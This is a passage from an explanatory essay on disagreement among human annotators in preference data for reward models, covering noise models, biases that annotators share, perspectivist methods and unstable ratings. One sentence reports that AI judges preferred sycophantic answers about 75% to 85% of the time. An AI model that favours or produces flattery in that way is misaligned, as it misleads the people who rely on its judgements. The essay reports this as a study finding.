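where *s*ₜ is the share of items whose true label is *t*, and *e*ₖ(*t*, *v*ₖ) is how often annotator *k* gives the label *v*ₖ when the truth is *t*. The symbol Π means the product over all annotators. Suppose annotator 1 is right 90% of the time, annotators 2 and 3 are each right 60% of the time, and both labels are equally common. If annotator 1 votes "good" and the other two vote "bad", the odds in favour of "good" are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6)², or 4 to 1. The majority loses.

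The method also distinguishes between kinds of error. An annotator might catch 95% of unsafe answers but also mark 40% of safe ones as unsafe. This annotator's "unsafe" vote multiplies the odds that an answer is unsafe by only 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4. A "safe" vote is much stronger evidence, and multiplies the odds that the answer is safe by 0.60/0.05, or 12.

It may seem impossible to grade annotators without an answer key, but accurate people agree with each other more than inaccurate people do. If both labels are equally common, and annotators *i* and *j* err independently and equally often on each label, their rate of agreement *A*ᵢⱼ satisfies

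2*A*ᵢⱼ − 1 = (2*p*ᵢ − 1)(2*p*ⱼ − 1)

Annotator 1 will agree with each of the others 58% of the time, and they will agree with each other 52% of the time. Anyone who knows only these three rates can work backwards: (2*p*₁ − 1)² = 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64, so *p*₁ is 0.9. (The equation also allows 0.1, which would mean that the annotators are mostly worse than chance.)

### Reliability inside the reward model

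Dawid–Skene cleans the labels before training starts. Another option is to keep every label and estimate reliability while fitting the reward model. Liu and colleagues describe a version of the Bradley–Terry model in which each annotator has a parameter β:

P(the annotator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(*a* − *b*)))

For a score gap of 1, an annotator with a β of 1 picks the better answer 73% of the time, as in the ordinary model. The figure is 88% with a β of 2, 55% with 0.2, and 50% with 0. Annotators whose choices look random therefore have little influence on the scores. People may be reliable on some kinds of prompt and not on others, so newer versions let β vary with the type of prompt. Some also use β to decide which annotator to ask next. A low β doesn't prove carelessness, however, because a careful person whose values differ from the majority's can also have one.

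### Removing contested items

The crudest way to reduce error is to delete comparisons from the training data. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on HH-RLHF over several passes and recorded the penalty for each comparison on each pass. They then made three overlapping training sets, each with half the data: the comparisons with the lowest average penalty, those with the highest, and those whose penalty fluctuated most. The last set included many pairs of responses that people find hard to tell apart. The researchers trained a reward model on each set, used it to train a language model, and had GPT-4 compare each language model's answers with reference answers.

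The low-penalty half of the data led to a better model than the full dataset did. On harmlessness, that model won 64% of its comparisons, against 40% for the full dataset and 23% for the fluctuating half. On helpfulness, the figures were 41%, 32% and 25%.

The procedure is circular, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, because a model trained on flawed labels is then used to identify them. To address this, they train two reward models side by side, each selecting the comparisons used to train the other. After they flipped 40% of the labels at random, accuracy on RewardBench, a public test of reward models, was 64% with no filtering, 68% when one model filtered its own data and 74% when two models filtered each other's data.

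Deleting split votes as probable mistakes also conflicts with the usual statistical advice. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the information in a comparison is proportional to *P*(1 − *P*), other things being equal, where *P* is one answer's chance of winning. This is 0.25 when the answers are evenly matched and about 0.05 when one has a 95% chance of winning. Liu and colleagues describe methods that seek out close contests for this reason. These methods use split votes to measure small gaps in quality.

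*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* deleted much less. Its data had a grade for each answer as well as a preference between the two, and it removed only the pairs in which the preferred answer had the lower grade, which made up less than 0.1% of the data. The paper kept both judgements when annotators agreed on which answer was better but disagreed on how much better.

### How label noise affects models

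Researchers usually measure the damage from wrong labels by randomly flipping some of the labels in an existing dataset. Zhang and colleagues did this with three datasets and a small reward model of 3 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of test comparisons in which the reward model scored the correct answer higher.

| Training data | Test | No flips added | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
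|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Its own test set | 68.1 | 66.5 | 60.0 |
| HH-RLHF | RewardBench | 66.5 | 65.8 | 64.4 |
| UltraFeedback | Its own test set | 72.6 | 67.3 | 62.6 |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench | 71.8 | 70.2 | 66.5 |
| Skywork-Reward | RewardBench | 83.9 | 69.4 | 60.6 |

Skywork-Reward, a carefully curated dataset, produced the best reward model but also had the largest drop, 23 points. HH-RLHF dropped only two points on the same test, perhaps because its labels were already so noisy.

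*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a gentler decline, partly because some of the random labels it substituted were correct by chance. Accuracy on RewardBench was 84% with the original labels, 80% with a quarter of them randomised, 76% with half randomised, and 53%, close to guessing, with all of them randomised.

Reward models can tolerate so much noise because random flips still leave most labels favoring the better answer. If people choose the better answer with probability 0.5 + *d*, and a researcher randomly flips a share *f* of the labels, the better answer wins with probability 0.5 + (1 − 2*f*)*d*. Flipping 20% of labels shrinks the better answer's edge to 60% of its true size, and flipping 40% shrinks it to 20%. When the edge is small, the number of comparisons needed to detect it grows with the inverse square of its size, so 20% flips require about 2.8 times as many comparisons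 and 40% flips require 25 times as many.

Label noise can do more harm once it reaches the language model. Zhang and colleagues trained one language model with a reward model fitted to unflipped labels, and another with a reward model fitted after 30% of the labels were flipped. The first won 74% of its comparisons and the second won 49%. The second also drifted further from its starting behaviour, and its answers got worse late in training. The damage was much smaller with direct preference optimization, where flipping 20% of the labels lowered the win rate on helpfulness from 86% to 83.5%.

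Training on problems with checkable answers may be more sensitive to errors. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found no harmless level of wrong answer keys. When half the keys were wrong, models trained with the proposed fixes still performed 3% to 7% worse than models trained the ordinary way on clean data.

Real errors probably don't fall evenly across items. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, made flips likelier for some answers than for others, and set aside 5% of the original labels as a clean reference. With its help, they estimated two rates for each answer: μ, the chance that a good answer gets a "bad" label, and ν, the chance that a bad answer gets a "good" one. These satisfy

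observed share of "good" = (1 − μ − ν) × true share + ν

If annotators mislabel 10% of good answers and 20% of bad ones, and 62% of the labels are "good", the true share of good answers is 60%. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety judgements, the reward model explained 65% of the variation in the clean labels without correction, 69% with one error rate for all answers, and 80% with separate rates. A language model trained with the corrected rewards scored 0.79 on the HarmBench safety test, up from 0.67.

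"Clean" here means the dataset's original labels, so the experiment shows that the method can recover these labels, whether or not they were right. The researchers' example of a noisy item is a choice between practical help and sympathy, and they simply assume that practical help is the true preference.

### Errors that annotators share

Human mistakes often favour particular kinds of answer, unlike random flips. Hosking and colleagues showed this in 2023 with the models of the time. They used hidden instructions to make models write either cautiously or authoritatively, and asked crowdworkers to mark factual errors. The researchers also checked a sample of 300 answers themselves. Crowdworkers missed many factual errors, and missed more of them when the answer sounded confident. They reported more factual errors in the cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found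 fewer in the cautious ones. When other crowdworkers gave overall quality scores, a factual error lowered an answer's score much less than a refusal did.

Voting cannot remove a mistake that annotators share. If a confident tone leads each annotator to the wrong answer 70% of the time, the majority of five is right only 16% of the time. Even occasional shared errors limit how accurate voting can be. Suppose all annotators are wrong on the same 20% of items, and each is right 87.5% of the time on the rest. Individual accuracy is still 70%, but five voters now reach 79%, instead of the 84% they would reach if their errors were independent, and no number of voters can get past 80%.

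Dawid–Skene can make matters worse when annotators share a bias. Suppose annotators 2 and 3 from the earlier example both tend to pick the longer answer, and so agree with each other 90% of the time, although each is still right only 60% of the time. By the same arithmetic, their estimated accuracy is now 95%, and the careful annotator's is 59%.

Researchers have studied length bias more than any other. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that longer answers are over-represented among preferred ones, and that training greatly amplifies a slight skew. In the data behind *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), preferred answers were only about three words longer on average. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government site where the public compares models, warns that a confident tone or more emojis may also win votes, and that some users may not read both answers.

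Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, show how far training can amplify a bias that annotators share. They added signatures to model answers and simulated 60 annotators who favoured certain kinds of name. The average bias was about 1 on the Bradley–Terry scale, enough for the answer with the favoured kind of name to win 73% of comparisons between equally good answers. Training raised a language model's use of the favoured kind of name from 50% to 96%.

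They also prove that votes alone can't reveal such a bias. Suppose each annotator *k* adds a bias θₖ to the score of any answer with some feature, such as length. Raising every θₖ by 1 and lowering the true score of every answer with that feature by 1 leaves the predicted votes unchanged. So the votes can show that one annotator likes long answers more than another does, but not whether annotators as a group like them too much.

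### Experts, finer criteria and corrections for bias

Those who see disagreement as error can reply that shared mistakes call for better judges and better questions. There is some evidence that better judges help. The researchers in Hosking and colleagues' study caught errors that crowdworkers missed, though they had also designed the test. In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, the experts' grades for role-play improved the reward model on every measure, while grades that came mostly from an AI model helped on some general tests and hurt on others. AI judges are not an obvious substitute, since *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that they preferred sycophantic answers about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

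The evidence on finer criteria is less encouraging. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising lawyers judged work that Claude Opus 4.6 had written for 30 legal tasks, with versions of each piece at three intended levels of quality. The lawyers scored some versions against a detailed checklist and compared others in pairs. The comparisons took less than half the time and matched the intended order much more closely, with an average rank correlation of 0.91, against 0.15 for the checklists.

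Single comparisons matched the intended order only 67% of the time, so much of that success came from pooling about 51 comparisons per task. Voting worked well here, at least for recovering the order the researchers intended. But they created the quality levels by varying the prompts, and the lawyers may have been responding partly to polish. The study doesn't show that comparisons expose false statements of law better than checklists do. Expert time is also expensive. Yang and colleagues valued the lawyers' roughly 3,100 judgements at about $48,500.

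Fact-checking aids, such as a search tool or links to sources, more directly address the mistakes that Hosking and colleagues found. Checking a claim takes far more work than noticing a refusal, and their annotators agreed less about factual errors (an AC1 of 0.64) than about refusals (0.94). An aid would reduce that work, though Hosking and colleagues didn't test one.

Developers can also name a bias and correct for it. Ferrara and colleagues add the θₖ terms during training so that the model doesn't treat every vote for a long answer as a vote for quality. With real judgements from MultiPref's 227 annotators, this removed about half of the extra length that ordinary training produced, with no loss in judged quality. However, *Reward Bias Substitution* cites two other corrections that made reward models less accurate overall and more than doubled their failures on prompts where annotators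 wanted the longer answer. Developers can't tell from the votes how much length is too much, so Ferrara and colleagues leave them to choose a target, and call that choice normative.

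## The view that disagreement carries information about people and tasks

Annotators can disagree even when they read carefully. *Truth Is a Lie* (Aroyo and Welty, 2015) describes a task in which people read medical sentences and chose the relation between two highlighted terms. All the annotators agreed that a sentence calling antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus expressed the relation "treats". Another sentence stated that during the Second World War, when antibiotics were in short supply, people used DDT to control the insects that spread typhus. The annotators split between "treats" and "prevents" for this sentence. A reader can infer from it that antibiotics treat typhus, but the sentence does not state this clearly.

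The split is useful to a developer because it marks the second sentence as a poor example of "treats". A majority vote discards that fact. Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, call this view data perspectivism and advocate methods that keep annotators' separate opinions instead of a single "gold standard" label. Perspectivists accept that some annotators are careless, but they argue that a split can also come from an ambiguous request or from differences in taste or values, and that nobody can tell these causes apart once the votes are merged into one label.

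### Ambiguous tasks

In CrowdTruth, the method that Aroyo and Welty developed, about 15 people read each sentence and tick one or more of 14 options (twelve relations, "none" and "other"). The researchers add up the ticks and give each option a score:

score of option *k* = *n*ₖ / √(Σ *n*ⱼ²)

where *n*ₖ is the number of ticks for option *k* and the sum runs over all the options. One sentence in their data drew five ticks for "causes", four for "side effect", three for "manifestation", two for "symptom" and one for "associated with". The square root of 25 + 16 + 9 + 4 + 1 is 7.4, so "causes" scores 0.67 and "side effect" 0.54. A vote would record only "causes", the choice behind a third of the ticks. A unanimous sentence scores 1 for its relation. The scores then serve as weights, so a machine loses less for misreading a sentence that people also found unclear.

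A low score can also indicate a flaw in the options. Both experts and crowdworkers struggled to tell whether a sentence expressed "causes" or "side effect", which suggests that the distinction makes sense in medicine but rarely appears in writing.

On this view, two standard remedies for error, guidelines and experts, can introduce errors of their own. The guidelines for one 2002 project took more than a year to write. They told annotators to treat locations as permanent, so annotators had to label Monica Lewinsky as located in Washington in a sentence about her getting away from the city. Such a rule raises agreement but makes the label worse. Medical experts marked "causes" in a sentence that mentioned only a "relationship" between haemophilia and a joint disease, because they knew that one causes the other. Crowdworkers read more literally, and the two groups were about equally accurate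 overall (81% and 79%).

A rise in agreement after clearer instructions doesn't prove that the earlier disagreement was error. Worries about pay can also raise agreement. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 346 papers on annotation and concluded that workers in insecure jobs often give the answer they think the customer wants, because an honest but unusual one may cost them money.

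Requests to chatbots can be ambiguous too. In an example from *Diverging Preferences*, a user told a model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a database program. In one response, the model spoke as the server and described how robust it was. The other response showed a command prompt and waited for input. Annotators disagreed about which was better, and the user's one-line request doesn't make clear which kind of response they wanted.

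### Differences in taste

*Diverging Preferences* draws on the individual labels behind two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, which their creators had previously released only in merged form. The researchers called a pair of answers contested if annotators chose different winners, and left out pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2 were contested. They then read samples of the contested pairs and recorded the likely reasons, often several for one pair. These were the commonest:

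| Likely reason for the split | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Two refusals in different styles | 20% | 0% |
| Refusals on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |

The researchers conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than annotators' errors. The table is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because they inferred the reasons from the answers instead of asking the annotators, and their list has no category for carelessness. If an annotator chose at random between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one, any resulting disagreement would probably be recorded as a difference in taste about length. Length is also the best-known bias that annotators share, so a preference based on it may itself be an error.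 The table does establish that most contested pairs differed in ways that reasonable people could disagree about.

The same study's results on reward models don't depend on why people disagreed. A good reward model should give the two answers in a contested pair similar scores, and the answers in an agreed pair very different ones. The researchers measured how often the score gap was smaller for a contested pair than for an agreed one. For Bradley–Terry models trained on majority labels, this happened 46% of the time on MultiPref and 48% on HelpSteer2, slightly below the 50% expected by chance. Training on every annotator's label didn't help (44% and 49%). An AI judge was no better, and picked a winner in 74% of MultiPref's contested pairs and 73% of its agreed ones.

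### Differences in values

People have more to disagree about when they judge safety than when they judge length. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. They recruited 123 Americans, balanced as far as possible across age and racial groups, who each rated every conversation on 16 safety questions. If a person answered "unsafe" to any question, their overall rating of the conversation was "unsafe". After the researchers removed 19 people for poor work, just over 60% of the overall ratings were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and the rest were "unsure". People in India and the United States rated a second set of 990 conversations, with 60 to 70 ratings for each.

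The usual panel of three to five raters would miss much of this. Suppose 40% of people consider a conversation unsafe. Three people chosen at random will all call it safe 22% of the time, which looks like perfect agreement. A majority of the three will call it unsafe 35% of the time. *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018), a later CrowdTruth paper, cites small panels as one reason datasets rarely capture disagreement. In the medical task, the mix of answers stabilized only at about 15 people per sentence.

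The company's safety experts also labelled the 350 conversations, and they disagreed with the crowd's majority label on 34% of them. The experts said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe" on 30% of the conversations, and the reverse happened on 4%. The crowd may have overlooked harms, much as crowdworkers overlook factual errors, or the experts, who write the company's rating guidelines, may have been applying a stricter standard than most people hold. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they need better ways to separate sincere disagreement from noise.

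Professional training doesn't remove differences of this kind. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists scored 360 chatbot responses to invented messages about problems such as self-harm, psychosis and addiction. The responses came from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. After practising together for 90 minutes, the psychiatrists worked alone and scored every response from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including empathy, correctness and likelihood of harm.

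The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between the responses rather than between the raters. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, depending on the quality being rated, and researchers usually call anything below 0.40 poor. Scores also differed more for responses that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, where mistakes would matter most, than for those about attention-deficit disorder.

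In interviews, the psychiatrists described different priorities. Expert A first considered whether a response could hurt someone. Expert B cared most about whether it would lead the person to seek help, since a safe but cold reply might make them close the chat. Expert C looked for attention to culture and circumstances. They differed most over "boundaries", which measured how clearly the chatbot stated its limits. Expert C gave high scores only to responses that reminded users they were talking to an AI and not a professional, and gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2. Expert A was satisfied if a response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help, and gave an average score of 3.8. Averaging a 4 from Expert A and a 2 from Expert C gives a 3, which represents neither expert's view.

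Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.20, which Jafari and colleagues take to mean that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others tended to score low. But a consistent difference in strictness would be enough to produce a negative alpha. If three raters gave every response a 4, a 3 and a 2, alpha would be about −0.5, even though they never disagreed about which response was better. The interviews are stronger evidence than the statistics because Expert C could state the rule behind the low scores and the reason for it. The study included only three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States, so it shows that such differences occur but not how common they are.

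### Several acceptable answers

Pairwise comparison can also hide agreement. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the year of Malaysia's independence, which is 1957 if the question means the Federation of Malaya and 1963 if it means the larger country that Malaya formed with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. A dataset that keeps only one winner would teach a model that the other answer is worse.

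The researchers used a language model to generate prompts on sensitive topics from Malaysian online discussions, such as religion, language and ethnicity, and had three models answer each one. Three people judged whether each answer was acceptable, gave a short written reason, and could accept as many answers as they liked. The final dataset has 107 prompts and 20 participants. On 85 of the prompts (79%), at least two answers each had the support of two of the three judges, so picking one winner would discard an answer that most of them accepted.

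That figure is less striking given that participants accepted 65% of all the answers. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have passed the same test. Chua and colleagues found that participants who accepted more answers were no less likely to side with the majority, but this is a weak check with only 20 people, and the written reasons are more reassuring. A simpler and more important result is that in 225 of 321 cases, a participant accepted more than one answer to the same prompt. In those cases, a forced choice would have recorded a win for one acceptable answer and a loss for another. People may still prefer one of two answers they accept, so both kinds of question are worth asking.

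### What pooling does to a divided group

Suppose 55% of annotators rank answer A over B over C, and the other 45% rank B over C over A. A wins a vote against either rival by 55 to 45, and everyone prefers B to C. If a developer collects equal numbers of comparisons for all three pairs and fits one Bradley–Terry model to them, the best fit scores B 0.53 above A and C 0.99 below A.

| Comparison | Annotators who choose the first | Fitted model's prediction |
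|---|---|---|
| A against B | 55% | 37% |
| A against C | 55% | 73% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

The model ranks B first, although most annotators prefer A, and it gets all three percentages wrong. Because the model gives each answer a single score, B's overwhelming win over C raises B's score. The ranking depends on each answer's average win rate, which is 55% for A, 72.5% for B and 22.5% for C.

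Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that this always happens when the data covers all pairs equally and doesn't record who made each choice. The fitted scores rank answers by average win rate, which is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks lower.

B may be an acceptable result, since no annotator puts it last, while 45% put A last. But the developer never decided to use this rule, and it has odd effects. If the developer had collected comparisons of A and B alone, A would have won. The 55% could also get their first choice by lying. If they pretended to prefer C to B, B's average win rate would fall to 45% and A would come first.

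A majority with a mild preference can outvote a minority with much more at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. A reward model trained on their choices would lead the chatbot to leave this information out. The researchers also prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from anonymous comparisons, however many there are.

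### Methods that keep the disagreement

The simplest alternative to a majority label is a soft label, which is the split itself. If 70 of 100 people prefer an answer, the training target is 0.7 instead of 1, and the penalty becomes

−0.7 ln *p* − 0.3 ln(1 − *p*)

where *p* is the model's predicted probability. The penalty is lowest when *p* is 0.7, so training settles on a score gap of about 0.85. With a target of 1, training would keep widening the gap. But a soft label still can't tell a divided group from an indifferent one. That may be one reason why training on everyone's labels didn't help in *Diverging Preferences*.

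Distributional methods therefore give each answer a range of scores. In one version of distributional preference learning, the model predicts an average score μ and a spread σ for every answer, and

P(a person prefers A to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. A large spread marks an answer as divisive, and a developer can choose to be cautious about such answers by judging each one on the low end of its range. An answer with an average of 2.5 and a spread of 1.5 beats one with an average of 2 and a spread of 0.2 if only averages count. At the first percentile, it loses by −1.0 to 1.5.

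Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on HH-RLHF, where some annotators had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They combined the two kinds of data without labeling which was which. Then they counted how often each reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model did so 25% of the time. The best distributional model did so 13% of the time when each answer was scored by the first percentile of its predicted rewards, and its accuracy on helpfulness was only two points lower, at 66%. Without this more cautious scoring, the distributional model preferred the harmful answer 32% of the time, more often than the ordinary model.

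Disagreement between people who all answer the same question has proved harder to learn. *Diverging Preferences* tested this kind of model on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, where the model predicted annotators' choices only 53% and 57% of the time, compared with 66% and 68% for an ordinary model. A revised version, which also learned from ties and from the strength of each preference, matched the ordinary model's accuracy and told contested pairs from agreed ones 62% and 58% of the time. On HelpSteer2, a model that predicted how many annotators would give each score from 1 to 5 reached 65%. These results are better than chance, but a developer who relied on them would still misjudge many pairs.

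A third approach is to model the annotators themselves. Aroyo and colleagues cite work on hate speech by Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, in which one network processes the text and separate outputs predict how each annotator would label it. A developer can then combine the predictions using any rule.

Jury learning, which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022, lets the developer choose whose judgments a model follows. The developer specifies the makeup of a jury, for example by gender or race, and the model predicts how its members would vote. Suppose 80% of annotators come from one group, of whom 30% consider a comment harmful, and 20% come from another, of whom 80% do. Overall, 40% consider it harmful, so a majority vote would allow it. A jury with six members from each group would be expected to vote 55% "harmful" and block it. The method doesn't determine which jury is right,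 but it makes the developer choose one openly, whereas the mix of annotators in an ordinary dataset depends on who signed up.

### When a model must give one answer

The most practical objection to this view is that a chatbot still has to give a reply. Perspectivists answer that the reply can depend on the kind of disagreement. If a request is ambiguous, the model can ask what the user meant or cover both readings. If people disagree about length, the user can choose. When experts disagree strongly about safety, Jafari and colleagues recommend more cautious behaviour or human review.

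Current tests don't always reward such behaviour. In *Diverging Preferences*, an AI judge scored replies to unclear requests an average of 8.5 out of 10 when they covered several readings and 6.9 when they asked for clarification. Among the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a test built from real conversations, the judge always favoured models that complied when others refused. The researchers suggest removing contested items from general tests of ability. Cautious replies can also do harm. A chatbot that ends a supportive conversation by sending the user to a doctor does most harm to people who can't afford one.

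Sometimes developers have to settle disagreements with a single rule, which means overriding somebody's view. Perspectivists reply that developers should choose the rule knowingly and keep the individual labels so that others can apply a different one. This is good advice about data, but in giving it, perspectivists concede that an openly chosen majority vote might be as defensible as the alternatives.

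### Telling dissent from carelessness

Treating every unusual answer as a perspective would preserve a lot of random clicking, so CrowdTruth scores the annotators. It measures how closely each annotator's answers match everyone else's, excluding the most confusing sentences. It also checks whether the annotator agrees with any other individual. CrowdTruth keeps annotators who disagree with the crowd but agree with a few others, and treats those who agree with nobody as low-quality workers. Aroyo and Welty report that these scores are more than 90% effective at finding such workers. But the rule protects a minority view only if several annotators hold it, so the only annotator from a small community could still be mistaken for a spammer.

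*DICES* relied more on behaviour, checking for people who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. The speed check doesn't depend on anyone's opinions. The same-label check is riskier, because Expert C, who gave 92% of responses the same score for boundaries, would have nearly failed it, and only the interview showed that those scores followed a rule. Asking annotators for their reasons is the most direct way to tell a principle from a habit, though it is slow and a chatbot can now supply plausible reasons.

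### Groups and individuals

Choosing juries by race or gender assumes that people in a group think alike. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, argue that perspectivist work leaves some assumptions about the causes of disagreement unaddressed. This one deserves particular scrutiny because a real difference between groups may be almost no help in predicting what a member thinks. If 45% of one group and 35% of another consider a conversation unsafe, the best guess for any individual in either group is still "safe". Even large gaps leave many exceptions. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which 73% of young Malay respondents supported continued privileges for the Bumiputera, Malaysia's Malay and indigenous peoples, so more than a quarter did not.

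The DICES data has the same limits. After the removals, each racial group had between 13 and 25 raters, and Latine raters agreed most among themselves on one measure, while white raters did on others. Aroyo and colleagues treat demographic labels as stand-ins for experiences that are hard to measure, and Munir and colleagues criticise datasets that reduce identity to a few coarse categories. Groups can still be useful for checking whether a model's errors fall mainly on some people, even if the members of a group don't all think alike.

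Perspectivists can instead predict votes by modeling individual annotators. This takes many ratings from each person, and HelpSteer2's annotators rated only about 75 pairs each on average. Jafari and colleagues propose a less demanding option, in which experts declare their clinical outlook before they start. A crisis line could then give more weight to the psychiatrists whose outlook fits its work. Both options assume that annotators' standards stay the same from week to week. The psychiatrists in the study scored each response only once, so it can't show how consistently each of them would have scored the same response again.

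## The view that many ratings record no settled preference

When people rate the same thing more than once, their scores can differ widely. One participant in the PRISM dataset rated the same short exchange three times. The user's message was "Hello" and the model's reply was "Hi there! How can I help you today?" On a scale from 1 to 100, the participant gave it 10, 50 and 100. These differences are hard to describe as errors, because nobody could say which score was correct, or as differences in perspective, because one person gave all three.

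Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argue that developers should ask whether ratings express preferences at all before asking how to combine them. The two views described so far both assume that annotators have something to report, either a correct answer they sometimes miss or a personal view that a majority vote hides. If an annotator has nothing to report, extra votes add no information, and a model of that individual learns a pattern that won't recur.

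### Opinions formed on the spot

The argument comes from survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people answered the same political questions months apart, their two sets of answers were only weakly related on several issues. Many respondents seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Later work found that answers shift substantially when a survey offers "I don't know", an option that most rating forms for language models lack.

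In 1995 the psychologist Paul Slovic described a milder problem, which is that people often construct a preference when asked for one, out of whatever considerations come to mind. They may choose A over B, then give B the higher score when asked to rate both. They also react differently to a "90% survival rate" and a "10% mortality rate". A constructed preference is real at the time, but it depends on the wording of the question and the form of the answer.

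Ghafouri and colleagues expect stable preferences where one answer is clearly better, and unstable ones where annotators judge values, such as political neutrality, harm or emotional support. They also accept that someone who picks the same answer in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that may be worth training on.

### One person's scores for identical answers

The researchers searched PRISM for pairs of ratings that the same person gave to nearly identical material. They called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by 15 points or more, and 136 of 683 pairs (20%) did. In 44 of these, the prompt, answer and model were identical. The gaps in the 44 cases ranged from 15 to 90 points and averaged 35. The researchers then judged which of four types each case belonged to.

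| Type | What lies behind the scores | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference | The greeting: 10, 50, 100 | 25 (57%) |
| Constructed preference | A judgement formed on the spot | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87, 54 | 14 (32%) |
| Measurement artefact | A misreading or a confusing task | A reply that only repeated the user's question: 47, 1 | 4 (9%) |
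| Genuine preference | A real view, not yet settled in this case | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person: 63, 85 | 1 (2%) |

They recommend that developers exclude non-attitudes or give them less weight, ask better questions where preferences are constructed, and fix the task or screen annotators where there are artefacts. Genuine preferences can be used for training, with perspectivist methods where people differ.

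The figure of 136 pairs overstates the problem, because the two answers were different in 71 of them, and a person who scores two different answers 20 points apart may simply prefer one. The counts are also hard to reconcile. An appendix reports 43,933 similar pairs at the same similarity threshold, of which 55% were inconsistent. The median participant's rate was 56%, which is close to 55% and far from 20%. Because the researchers classified only the conflicts, their results don't show how often people gave identical answers the same score.

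The ratings may also have been close together in time. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) reports that the whole task took about 70 minutes on average. After the first exchange, participants saw two answers at a time from the same model, so some identical answers may have appeared side by side. Participants scored answers with a slider that showed no number, which makes it hard to repeat a score exactly, and the paper acknowledges that this format adds noise to each person's scores. Some participants may also have used the slider to rank the answers in front of them, in which case a plain greeting could score 100 beside three worse replies and 10 beside three better ones.

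The classification is the weakest step. The researchers called a case a non-attitude when they couldn't think of a plausible reason to prefer a higher or lower score, so it isn't surprising that they put all 18 cases with generic content in that category. A lapse of attention would produce the same scores. The results also don't fit the paper's main worry well, because all 25 non-attitudes concerned generic or factual exchanges, and none of the 18 cases involving opinions, values or creative and other tasks was classified as one. A rating of a greeting that reflects no stable preference is harmless unless developers train on it. The 14 constructed preferences, in which the annotator may have had real but competing reasons, matter more for values.

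### Harm ratings for similar requests

The second dataset, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), contains ratings of requests instead of answers. On a scale from 0 to 100, 100 Americans rated how harmful it would be for an AI assistant to help with each of 150 requests. Each person rated each request only once, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared each person's scores for requests that were similar in meaning. They found seven such pairs of requests and judged three of them to be equivalent. Of 281 pairs of scores for these three, 71% were within 15 points of each other and 16.7% were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to one request for a way to run a nuclear reactor unsafely and 0 to the other request in the pair.

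In each of the other four pairs, the researchers judged one request more harmful than the other. Annotators scored the more harmful request at least 15 points lower about 8% of the time. One annotator gave 100 to a request for a story about children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version. These reversals are better evidence of instability because few value systems would produce that order, though a slip of the slider could.

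A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and the label is debatable for the first three. Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each starting request, from harmless to clearly harmful, and kept at most two versions of each. Two very similar requests in the final set are therefore probably versions of the same starting request, and the model was supposed to make one more harmful than the other. For the reactor pair, the annotators' average scores were 80 and 65. One request mentions ignoring alarms, while the other mentions maximising power output, which sounds more like engineering. Some annotators may have been responding to that difference.

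The results also depend on the threshold. In a larger pool of 3,000 pairs from PluriHarms, 37% differed by at least 15 points, but only 15% differed by at least twice the standard deviation of that annotator's own score gaps. Ghafouri and colleagues also ran a small survey with two reworded pairs, in which two of the 15 participants changed a score by 15 points or more.

### Whether removing inconsistent annotators changes the verdict

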